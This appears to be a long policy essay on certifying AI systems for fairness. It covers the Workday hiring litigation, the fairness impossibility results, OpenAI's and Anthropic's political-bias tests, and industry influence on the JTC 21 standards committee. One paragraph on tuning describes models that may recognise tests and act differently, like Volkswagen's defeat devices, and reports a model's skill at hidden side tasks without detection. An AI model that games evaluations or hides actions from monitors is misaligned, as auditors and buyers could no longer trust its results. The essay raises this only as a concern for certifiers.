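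That order only let the plaintiffs notify other people over 40 that they could join the age claim. At that stage, Judge Rita Lin asked only whether the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged a common policy. She did not rule on the merits, although some headlines implied that she had. More than 15,000 people have since joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

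The court has made more progress on who is responsible, a question no certifier could have settled. Workday says its customers make all the hiring decisions. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue, because Workday's tools allegedly take part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, her ruling means a vendor can be directly liable for its own part in discrimination, whether or not its customers are. The next month she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

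The plaintiffs have had much more trouble getting evidence, partly because their own lawyers delayed. In the court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin noted that the lawyers had had a list of Workday's customers for three months but had not subpoenaed any of them.

But the law also kept some evidence from them. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over data from its bias tests. Maatman and colleagues report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she considered the data privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Beeler also held that mentioning the tests outside court does not waive the privilege, so Workday can still tell the public that it tests for bias. A spokesperson told ITPro that the company tests its products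 "rigorously" to confirm that they do not harm protected groups.

She also found that Workday doesn't control its customers' data on applicants, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. But she ordered Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire.

On 10 November, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and reject a class action that could include millions of applicants. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data does not include ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

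Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as at nearly 500 that had not. Comparing the two groups is a good idea, but the plaintiffs' statements are weak evidence because they joined the case after being rejected or ignored, and so would report bad outcomes with or without the feature. A useful comparison would need the scores and results of everyone who applied.

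Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. No court has yet ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate. Even a judgment against Workday would concern features that it built or bought over several years and that customers set up differently. An employer choosing software in 2028 would still need to know about the current version.

### Disclosure instead of a verdict

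Some of the critics therefore want standards that make companies produce evidence before anyone sues. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default*, propose standards that set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting. The people with the authority to make a value choice in a particular setting would then have that evidence when they make it.

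For Marlow, such a standard might require a public page for each version of its program, with all four rates for men and women, the number and source of the test applications, and the reasons for setting the pass mark at 70. A hospital short of nurses might refuse to buy a program that turned away 30 per cent of suitable women. A regulator could ask why Marlow had not lowered the pass mark. If an applicant sued, her lawyer would not first have to argue about whether the figures were privileged.

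This last benefit depends on compulsory disclosure. After Beeler's ruling, Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommended that companies run bias tests under the direction of lawyers to keep the tests privileged. The threat of a lawsuit may lead companies to test more, but it also gives them a reason to hide the results. A legal duty to publish specified figures would limit how much they could hide.

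Disclosure also answers part of the case for standards. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that without standards, every provider would have to invent its own way to prove compliance, and assessors would struggle to compare the results. If providers disclosed results measured by a common method, assessors could compare them without a shared pass mark.

Outside audits and lawsuits usually begin after people have lost jobs or loans, whereas a certifier can stop a bad system before anyone uses it. Supporters of audits can reply that outsiders can test a language model on the day it goes on sale, and that a test before the sale is only a prediction of how customers will use a system. This reply is weak for a program like Marlow's, which outsiders can't reach, so somebody with access has to test it before it is used.

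Buyers also have a fair complaint. A bank that must choose between five hiring programs next month can't wait for a court ruling, and a small shop may not know what a false negative rate is. Published figures help the bank much more than the shop. A seal helps the shop only if it stands for something the shop cares about, and Gornet and Maxwell deny that a seal of fairness could do that.

### A certificate for the testing

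A middle position is to keep certificates but limit them to facts that another assessor could check. For example, an assessor could attest that it tested version 4 of Marlow's program on 5,000 applications for office jobs, that it followed a published method, and that Marlow has disclosed all the results. The assessor would not need a mandate to define fairness.

*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) proposes a similar scheme without an independent assessor. Companies would audit their own systems on a fixed schedule and publish the results on a central platform, with a link that users would see just before using the system. Those that complied might get a badge like the CE mark. The paper says the scheme would not be easy to enforce. A company that tests itself can also choose an easy sample, which is where an independent assessor would help most.

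The method would still involve some value choices, such as which groups to compare, and it would have to suit the system's use. In her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) argues that standards meant for every kind of AI become too vague to apply, and proposes writing them for particular uses. The more specific the standards become, the closer the people writing them will come to making the choices that she and Maxwell wanted to leave to judges.

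Buyers might also assume that a system is fair because it has a certificate showing it was tested. The simplest precaution is to print the results on the certificate, such as "passed 60 per cent of men and 42 per cent of women; turned away 10 per cent of suitable men and 30 per cent of suitable women". Marlow would probably not pay for a certificate that said this, so a voluntary scheme would mostly attract companies with better figures.

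## Whether fairness can be written as a pass-or-fail test

A certificate that lists all four rates leaves customers to decide which of them matters. Most would rather see the word "passed", and the four positions first differ on whether anyone can write a test that would justify it. Standards committees and licensed verifiers need such a test, or at least a target to measure against. A public authority might have a better mandate to choose the target, but its engineers would face the same mathematical problem. Gornet and Maxwell want judges to decide what counts as a violation, and think nobody should fix the answer in advance.

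### Why the rates conflict

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply through Marlow's program for jobs as electricians. Half of the men but only a fifth of the women could do the job well, because fewer women have trained for it. A customer asks for the same precision (80 per cent) and the same false negative rate (20 per cent) in both groups, and Marlow meets both requirements.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
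| Suitable applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Passed and suitable | 40 | 16 |
| Passed but unsuitable | 10 | 4 |
| Precision | 80% (40 of 50) | 80% (16 of 20) |
| False negative rate | 20% (10 of 50) | 20% (4 of 20) |
| False positive rate | 20% (10 of 50) | 5% (4 of 80) |

Unsuitable men are now four times as likely as unsuitable women to reach a recruiter, though Marlow did nothing to favour them. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula behind this. Let p be the share of a group that is suitable. The suitable people whom the program passes make up p × (1 − false negative rate) of the group. For each of them, the program also passes (1 − precision) ÷ precision unsuitable people, which at 80 per cent precision means one for every four. Dividing those unsuitable people by everyone in the group who is unsuitable, 1 − p, gives:

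false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for the men and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for the women. If p differs between the groups and the other two rates on the right side of the equation are equal, the false positive rates must differ.

Marlow could raise the women's false positive rate to 20 per cent by passing 12 more unsuitable women. But half of the women it passed would then be unsuitable, and recruiters would learn to trust a woman's pass less than a man's. To keep precision at 80 per cent as well, Marlow would have to pass 64 suitable women, but only 20 suitable women applied.

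Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a program courts use to predict reoffending. Among 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. Because these rates differed and COMPAS had similar precision for both groups, its error rates had to differ. If the false negative rates had been equal, the formula would put the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times as high as for white defendants. It was actually nearly twice as high, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. The journalists who called the program biased and the company that defended it were both right about their numbers. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

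Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability. Their first condition is calibration, which means, for example, that 70 per cent of the people in each group who score 70 per cent turn out to be suitable. The second is that suitable people in one group get the same average score as suitable people in the other, and the third is the same condition for unsuitable people. A program can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal shares of suitable people. The proof covers any way of assigning scores, so replacing the program with human recruiters would not remove the conflict.

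The second exception applies to Marlow because half of the men and half of the women in its original results were suitable. The arithmetic therefore did not require it to turn away three times as many suitable women as men.

A company that blames the arithmetic should also have to defend its figure for p. Kleinberg and colleagues measure reoffending by future arrests. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the measured shares of reoffenders will differ even if the groups behave alike. The label "suitable" has the same weakness when it rests on ratings from managers who may be biased.

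### How much approximate fairness helps

No sensible standard would require exact equality. But Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come even close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the groups' shares are close to equal. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) likewise finds that the impossibility weakens gradually as the conditions loosen.

Even a small tolerance can be enough for a program to meet a standard on false positive rates, precision and false negative rates together. Suppose Marlow improves its electrician program until it passes only two unsuitable men and one unsuitable woman. The false positive rate falls to 4 per cent for men and 1.25 per cent for women, precision rises to 95 and 94 per cent, and the false negative rate stays at 20 per cent for both. The program would meet a standard that allowed gaps of five percentage points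 on each measure. But it passes 42 men and 17 women, an impact ratio of 0.40, which is far below the four-fifths line.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of these three rates that two groups could have. When they allowed each rate to differ between the groups by up to five points, they found many acceptable combinations as long as the shares of each group with the predicted outcome differed by less than 20 points. In real data on employment in New York, where those shares ranged from 42 to 50 per cent across racial groups, they could satisfy the limits however many people they selected. They could not do so at all for a German exam in Ukraine, where the predicted outcome was three times as common among rural pupils as urban ones.

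The search on real data used the true outcomes, which Marlow would not have when it screened applicants. The search proves that a fair selection exists, but a program working from application forms might never find it.

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) explains why accuracy helps in terms of a "total unfairness budget". If scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group, the weighted sum of the three kinds of unfairness equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by how unevenly the groups divide between suitable and unsuitable people. Among the electricians, men are 71 per cent of the suitable applicants and 38 per cent of the unsuitable ones, so the multiplier is the difference, about 0.33. Halving the mean squared error would halve the total. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged only moves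 unfairness from one form to another, and one that reduces accuracy adds to the total. The sum can also hide problems, because a gap that hurts women can cancel one that hurts men.

The shares themselves can change when people respond to the decision rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models such responses and shows that some rules can then equalise error rates and precision, even between very different groups. For instance, more women might train as electricians if they expected the program to recognise their skills. An assessor couldn't test for that response using only last year's applications.

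Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) raise a more general objection in *The Pokémon Theorem*. They prove that whenever the data on two groups differ, a program that meets every criterion on a finite list will still violate some other criterion, even if the groups have equal shares of suitable people. Longer lists can shrink the worst remaining difference but never guarantee that it is zero. This is a strong argument against certifying a program as simply "fair", but a weaker one against certifying that it meets a named metric, because the violated criterion might be one that nobody cares about, such as one comparing the average length of men's and women's CVs.

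A committee can therefore get around the impossibility results by choosing a metric for each use and allowing some tolerance, but it would then have to defend the choice.

### The choices inside a single metric

To turn the impact ratio into a pass-or-fail test for hiring programs, a committee must also decide whom to compare, what data to use, and how to treat a company that games the ratio.

In *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act*, Veale looked for decisions like these in the European Commission's original proposal for the Act. He considers the duty to examine data for bias the most obvious case, but warns against treating it as the main one. Article 9 required providers to reduce risks to an acceptable level without specifying whether the risks were to individuals or to communities. Article 10 required them to state their "relevant assumptions", such as that school grades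 measure achievement or that recorded crimes measure crime. Under Article 14, someone had to decide how uncertain an output must be before the system warns its user. Article 15 required an "appropriate" level of accuracy but left open whether laboratory tests were enough or real-world trials were needed.

Veale points out that a committee that fixes a confidence level for warnings makes a value choice, while one that leaves the level to providers has not really set a standard. Gornet finds that committees have so far kept standards general to avoid hard value choices, and *Standardised bias?* observes that the published European documents on bias do not address the disagreement over what bias is.

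The result of a fairness test can depend on which groups are compared. Suppose four groups of equal size apply, and a program passes 60 per cent of white men and of Black women but only 40 per cent of white women and of Black men. Men and women then both pass at a rate of 50 per cent, as do Black and white applicants, so separate tests for sex and race would show no disparity.

Testing every combination of sex, ethnic group and age band makes false alarms more likely. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 groups, or 29 comparisons with the most selected one. If each comparison had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and they were independent, a program that favoured no group would still fail at least one about three times in four. Bell and colleagues add that the shares of suitable people usually differ more between narrow groups than between broad ones, which makes it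 harder to satisfy several metrics at once.

Similar programs can also get very different results under a single threshold. A program that passed 90 per cent of men and 73 per cent of women, a gap of 17 points, would meet the four-fifths threshold, but one that passed 2 per cent of men and 1.5 per cent of women, a gap of half a point, would be flagged.

The assessor then needs a test population. Suppose a program passes 80 per cent of suitable people and 20 per cent of unsuitable people. If half of the applicants are suitable, 80 per cent of those it passes will be suitable, but if only a fifth of the applicants are, that figure falls to 50 per cent. Marlow could score very well on graduates applying to banks, then sell the program to a supermarket. Veale points out that a provider doesn't use the system itself and may know little about where its customers will use it.

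Race and religion are harder to test than sex because employers often do not record them. An assessor could ask applicants, some of whom would not answer, or guess from names and addresses. Suppose a program selects 60 per cent of white applicants and 42 per cent of Black applicants, the two groups are equal in size, and the assessor wrongly assigns one in five people in each group to the other. The measured rates would be 56.4 and 45.6 per cent, so the impact ratio would appear to be 0.81 instead of 0.70, and the program would pass.

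Marlow might also close a gap by making one group worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. Its original program turned away 10 per cent of suitable men and 30 per cent of suitable women. It could equalise the rates by passing ten more suitable women or by rejecting ten more suitable men. Either change would pass a test that measures only the gap, although the second helps no woman directly and leaves employers with fewer good candidates. By Elzayn and Goldin's reasoning, a change that makes scores less accurate also increases the total unfairness to be divided up. A standard could discourage levelling down by limiting the false negative rate in every group as well as the gap between groups. It would then have to set the share of suitable people a program may reject, which is another value choice.

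The obvious technical fix, a separate pass mark for each sex, is not legal everywhere. In 1991, the US Congress banned the use of different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests.

### How companies score a chatbot's politics

Two of the largest AI companies have published tests for viewpoint slant, each with its own idea of a balanced answer.

The test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) has about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, with five versions of the question for each, from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. On immigration, one version complains of "racist border militarization" and another says that the country "is being invaded". A second AI model grades the answers for five faults:

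- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering one side more fully than the other without being asked to
- refusing to discuss a political question without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores among OpenAI's older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Most of the bias appeared in answers to emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones.

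Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model pairs of requests for the same kind of work from opposite political sides, such as a defence of Democratic health policy and a defence of Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checks whether the two answers match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three good paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and also measures how often the model mentions opposing views and how often it refuses.

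Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent on even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. The ranking depends on the measure. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46 per cent of its answers, but refused 5 per cent of requests, while Grok 4 refused almost none.

The scores have hardly changed since. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and names three outside organisations helping to review how its models handle political conversations. By September, the test had its own part in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, alongside the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which tests for social stereotypes.

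Neither company claims that a model can be perfectly neutral. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero for bias. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and that fewer models will count as even-handed as a test compares more aspects of their answers. A certifier of neutrality would therefore also need to set a tolerance, but would have nothing comparable to applicant counts to base it on.

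### How prompts, graders and midpoints change the score

A chatbot's score depends heavily on the mix of questions. Anthropic gives all its topic pairs equal weight, so a chatbot that was even-handed on 140 of 150 topics and slanted on the other ten would score 93 per cent. But if half of all political conversations were about those ten topics, users would get slanted answers in half of their political conversations. OpenAI's estimate that less than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias has a similar problem, because it covers answers on all subjects. If one answer in a hundred were about politics, the estimate would be consistent with bias in nearly 1 per cent of political answers.

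Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that Anthropic's research centred on American politics and on a single exchange between a person and the chatbot. The test would therefore miss a slant that builds up over a long conversation.

Changing the grader can also change the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of pairs of answers when they judged even-handedness. Their overall scores differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, this was because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and people disagreed, while Claude counted that as failing to do what the user asked. Both readings are defensible, and a standard would have to choose one.

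Human graders agreed only 85 per cent of the time in a similar exercise, so AI graders are more consistent. They could still be consistently wrong if they had learned the same slant from similar training data. In Stanford research described by Harrison (2025), both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how popular models discussed contentious topics. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's later scores, because an answer can seem slanted to readers even if the model would have argued the other side equally well on request. But a buyer who wanted a chatbot that customers of both parties would trust might care more about readers' perceptions than about those scores.

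The most political choice is where to put the midpoint. OpenAI drew many of its topics from the platforms of the main American parties, so a balanced answer will tend to fall between Democrats and Republicans. A German or Brazilian tester would put the middle elsewhere. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, so someone has to decide which questions are settled. Governments have a stake in that decision. Axios points out that President Trump's order on AI procurement defines bias in a way that favours his administration's position on contested issues such as diversity programmes.

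Finally, the tester has to choose which version of the product to test. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok 4 and Llama 4 with system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. It says such instructions can appreciably change a model's even-handedness. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings that let users change ChatGPT too, by adjusting its tone and adding their own instructions.

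A pass mark of 95 per cent would be hard to justify, because Claude Opus 4.1 would have passed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have failed over a difference that Anthropic calls very small.

### Chance, tuning and updates

Hiring tests produce close calls as well. Suppose Marlow's program would pass 50 per cent of all men and 42 per cent of all women in the long run, a true impact ratio of 0.84. An assessor tests it on 100 men and 100 women against a threshold of 0.80. By chance alone, the program would fail more than a third of the time, and a program with a true ratio of 0.76 would pass about as often. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, each mistake would happen about one time in six, and with 10,000 of each it would almost never happen.

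Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that auditors should stop comparing a single number with a fixed threshold like the four-fifths rule. That comparison raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. Ferrara instead proposes a statistical test suited to the size of each group, which also identifies groups too small to support any conclusion. If only 50 of 1,000 women tested were over 60, for example, the result for those 50 would be about as unreliable as a test on 100 men and 100 women.

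A statistical test still requires deciding who should bear the uncertainty. An assessor might pass Marlow only if 95 per cent confident that the true ratio is at least 0.80. In a test of 100 men and 100 women where half of the men pass, the program would then have to pass slightly more women than men. If the assessor instead failed Marlow only when 95 per cent confident that the true ratio was below 0.80, a measured ratio of about 0.60 would be enough to pass. Statistics cannot settle whether the law should prefer the first rule, which protects applicants, or the second, which protects companies.

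Larger samples solve much of this, but they don't stop companies from tuning a program to the test. Some tuning is legitimate. OpenAI built its political test partly to train its models, and Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed, which its own test measures. Anthropic has published that test's prompts and grading instructions, which other developers can use to check its results or to train a model that does better on those prompts than in ordinary conversation. An assessor could keep some questions secret and replace them often, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the assessor.

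Tuning can hide unequal treatment in hiring too. Ferrara describes how a model might favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the totals are equal. Marlow's program might mark women down for career breaks and up for volunteering. The proposed check is to train a second program to predict each applicant's sex from explanations of the first program's decisions. If it predicts better than chance, the first program treats men and women differently, even if their selection rates match.

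Some systems might recognise the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, until American regulators exposed the scheme in 2015. A language model could do the same without being programmed to, because it could infer from the wording that it was being tested. A request to argue for one party's health policy, in the standard phrasing of a published test set, is a fairly strong hint. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a review of "verbalized grader awareness", meaning mentions of a grader during training. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. That isn't evidence of cheating on a bias test, but a certifier should compare test answers with a sample of answers from real use.

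Updates can make even a sound result obsolete. In November 2025 Anthropic reported scores for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and by April 2026 it was reporting them for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. It also regularly changes its chatbot's system prompt, so the product can change while the model keeps its name. One of Marlow's customers could cause a similar problem by raising the pass mark from 70 to 80, which might leave the ranking of applicants unchanged but sharply reduce the share of women who pass.

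### Wording an honest certificate

These problems rule out "fair", "unbiased" and "politically neutral" as wording for a certificate. They leave room for a narrower statement, such as:

> Version 4.2, with a pass mark of 70, passed women at 0.86 times the rate of men (95 per cent confidence interval 0.81 to 0.91). It was tested on 3 March 2027 using applications from 2,500 men and 2,500 women for office jobs in Ireland. This certificate is void if Marlow retrains the program or a customer changes the pass mark.

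A customer can see from this which metric the assessor used, for which people, and when. The assessor could add the word "passed" if a named standard set the threshold, because the certificate would then show that the value judgment came from the standard. A chatbot's certificate would need to specify the set of prompts, the grader, the system prompt and the country whose politics it covers, which may be more than most buyers would read.

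Experiments could settle part of the dispute over pass-or-fail tests. Several assessors could independently apply the same draft standard to the same program. If they reached the same verdict, and employers later saw similar results with their own applicants, supporters of standards committees would have good evidence that a test can work for that use. Gornet and Maxwell would then have a weaker case for leaving every threshold to a judge. If the assessors agreed but results varied widely between employers, the argument that bias depends on context would look much stronger.

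The most useful evidence about licensed verifiers would be how often they detect faults that a government has planted in test programs. The case for a public authority depends more on how often the choice of metric changes the verdict. Who chooses the metric would matter less if most real hiring programs got the same verdict on every reasonable one. But if verdicts often changed with the metric, as they did for COMPAS, whoever chose it would be deciding which programs could be sold.

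## Whether committees are captured or settle for the weakest rule

If the choice of metric decides which hiring programs can be sold, the companies that sell them have good reason to want to influence it. In Europe, that choice belongs to JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that is drafting the bias standard, prEN 18283. Critics complain that such committees are captured, meaning that businesses end up writing the rule that was meant to constrain them. Critics also complain that these committees settle for the weakest rule, because a committee that works by consensus drops whatever any strong party opposes, until little remains except definitions and procedures.

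A committee can have either problem without the other. A captured committee may write a strict rule if the rule hurts a competitor, and a committee with no company members may agree on a weak one. Some remedies for capture could make the weakest-rule problem worse.

### Steel pipes and boiler valves

Two of the best-documented cases of capture reached the US Supreme Court. The first concerned conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. The National Fire Protection Association is a private body whose electrical code many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 it was due to vote on approving plastic conduit, which one of its expert panels had already supported. The steel conduit industry recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association and vote against approval, and paid more than $100,000 for their memberships and expenses. At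 the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel group had got around the rules but not broken them. A jury later awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law tripled. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the largest producer of steel conduit could not escape liability by arguing that it was only trying to influence the governments that adopt the code.

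The second case required far fewer people. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a boiler code that most states had made law. In 1971 a small company called Hydrolevel was winning customers for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. A vice-president of the market leader, McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted that part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking ASME about devices with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who prepared a reply suggesting that such a device could be dangerous. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable for what its volunteers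 had done with its apparent authority, even though ASME had gained nothing.

Companies in both cases used a strict rule, or a strict reading of one, against a rival. A large software company could do the same to Marlow by supporting a bias standard that required test data from 10,000 men and 10,000 women for every use. The requirement would sound careful, but few small companies could collect that much data. Critics of JTC 21 mostly fear the opposite, a lax rule that suits the whole industry. Antitrust law offers little protection against a lax rule, because Indian Head and Hydrolevel could sue as competitors that had lost sales, and a woman whom Marlow's program turned down is not a competitor.

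### How one company gets several voices

CEN's voting rules prevent the steel makers' exact tactic, because countries vote and 230 recruits in one country would still have only that country's vote. But a company can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch, and ask to take part in each delegation. *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, describes how this works at JTC 21. One expert noticed people from seven countries expressing very similar opinions, then realised that "they all have the same line manager".

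A draft starts in a working group, where experts speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries. Companies that already have an internal policy on bias can offer it as the first text, and everyone else then has to argue for changes. Each country's committee later agrees a position on the draft, which its delegation presents at European level. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. Heads of delegation have to present the agreed position, but they have usually had plenty of chances to shape it.

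Small organisations struggle to keep up because they have to pay for travel and hotels, learn a complicated procedure and read many drafts. One participant from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents. ETUC, the trade union confederation, can send experts to the European committee but has no vote there. It could try to influence the votes through the national bodies, but it said in its slides for a January event, published by CEN-CENELEC (2026), that "we do not have 34 experts", one for each member country.

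Companies with staff in many countries therefore have an advantage even if everyone follows the rules. This advantage is a reason to suspect capture, but it does not prove that any company got the text it wanted.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages. It found 143 people who said they were involved in the committee or whom others described as involved.

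| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Euronews (2025) reported at least three from Google, but two of them had recently left the company.

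The count is limited because the group could not confirm every person's membership and the committee was larger than its sample. The group saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions committee work online, but consultants looking for clients might well mention it more often than civil servants.

The national committees, which determine the votes, look at least as unbalanced. In the few countries that publish membership lists, industry held more than half the seats on the AI committee. Civil society held only two of the 89 seats in Britain and 4 per cent in France. These figures may understate the problem, because an official in one national committee said only about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the text.

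In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission accepted that industry was in the majority, but called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It said more than 200 experts were registered. But a year later it told the European Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

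The new claim came from a survey that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness ran in spring 2025. According to ETUC, 146 of 195 eligible participants replied. That is a good response rate, but the results may not be representative, according to the newsletter. If "more than half" means at least 74 of the 146, and all 49 non-respondents worked in industry, the true share outside industry could be as low as 38 per cent.

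The two counts may be consistent, because the campaign group counted consultants with companies, whereas a consultant answering the survey might have ticked "independent". If the 24 consultants in the campaign group's sample were counted as independent instead, the company share would fall from 55 to 38 per cent. Whether a consultant is independent depends on the client, and consultants on JTC 21 do not have to name their clients publicly.

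The best evidence about influence comes from a dispute over which standard Europe should use to meet the AI Act's rules on quality management. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies had pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard. A Microsoft employee had edited that document at ISO and was also JTC 21's editor on the subject. The committee went through the text line by line and wrote a different standard, EN 18286, instead. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and some participants suspected that delay was the aim.

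JTC 21 is therefore better described as dependent on industry than as captured by it, because companies supply much of the labour and many of the first drafts but can be overruled.

### Why consensus favours an open text

Suppose JTC 21 had no company members, and three groups of academics and campaigners had to agree on a test for Marlow's hiring program. One group wants an impact ratio of at least 0.80. Another wants false negative rates within five percentage points of each other, and thinks a selection-rate target would be unfair to better-qualified applicants. The third objects to any number because it wants judges to decide. Each group would oppose the others' rules, but all three could accept a requirement that Marlow choose a suitable metric and record its reasons. Marlow could then choose precision, the measure on which its program looks best for women.

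The open wording wins in this example because it is everyone's second choice, not because anyone has behaved badly. Real committees have a further reason to prefer it, because requirements cost companies money and recommendations need not. An expert who works at both ISO and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that lobbying by technology companies often kept ISO's AI texts to recommendations. JTC 21's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that many stakeholders preferred best practice to enforceable requirements. He also said that standards bodies tend to focus more on process than on outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce.

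Under consensus, an objection can block a rule only if it comes from an *important* interest and concerns a *substantial* point, and someone has to judge which objections qualify. If a working group's leader treats an objection from Microsoft as substantial and one from a small equality group as a detail, consensus will weaken only the rules that companies dislike.

More seats for civil society would help to correct that imbalance, but could also make it harder to agree on a numerical threshold. In the example above, each new group with its own idea of fairness might oppose the threshold proposed. This matters less where the new groups agree, for instance that Marlow should at least have to publish its results.

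### What the bias documents require

ISO and IEC have published two documents on bias that JTC 21 could build on. The first, ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), is a technical report, which informs readers but contains no requirements. It defines bias as a systematic difference in how a system treats some objects, people or groups compared with others, and explains how bias can come from people's assumptions, data or engineering decisions. It also describes several fairness metrics, including ones based on selection rates and error rates, but does not specify which to use, so Marlow could not fail it.

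ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024), a technical specification on treating "unwanted bias" in machine learning, contains requirements. It covers systems that sort cases into categories or predict a number, so it would apply to Marlow's scores. It describes techniques for reducing bias, such as adjusting the training data. The organisation using it identifies the people the system affects, sets acceptance criteria, checks the data, tests the results and monitors them after release. Marlow could fail by skipping one of these steps. But it would set its own acceptance criteria, so an 18-point gap between men and women would be acceptable if Marlow had decided in advance to tolerate 20.

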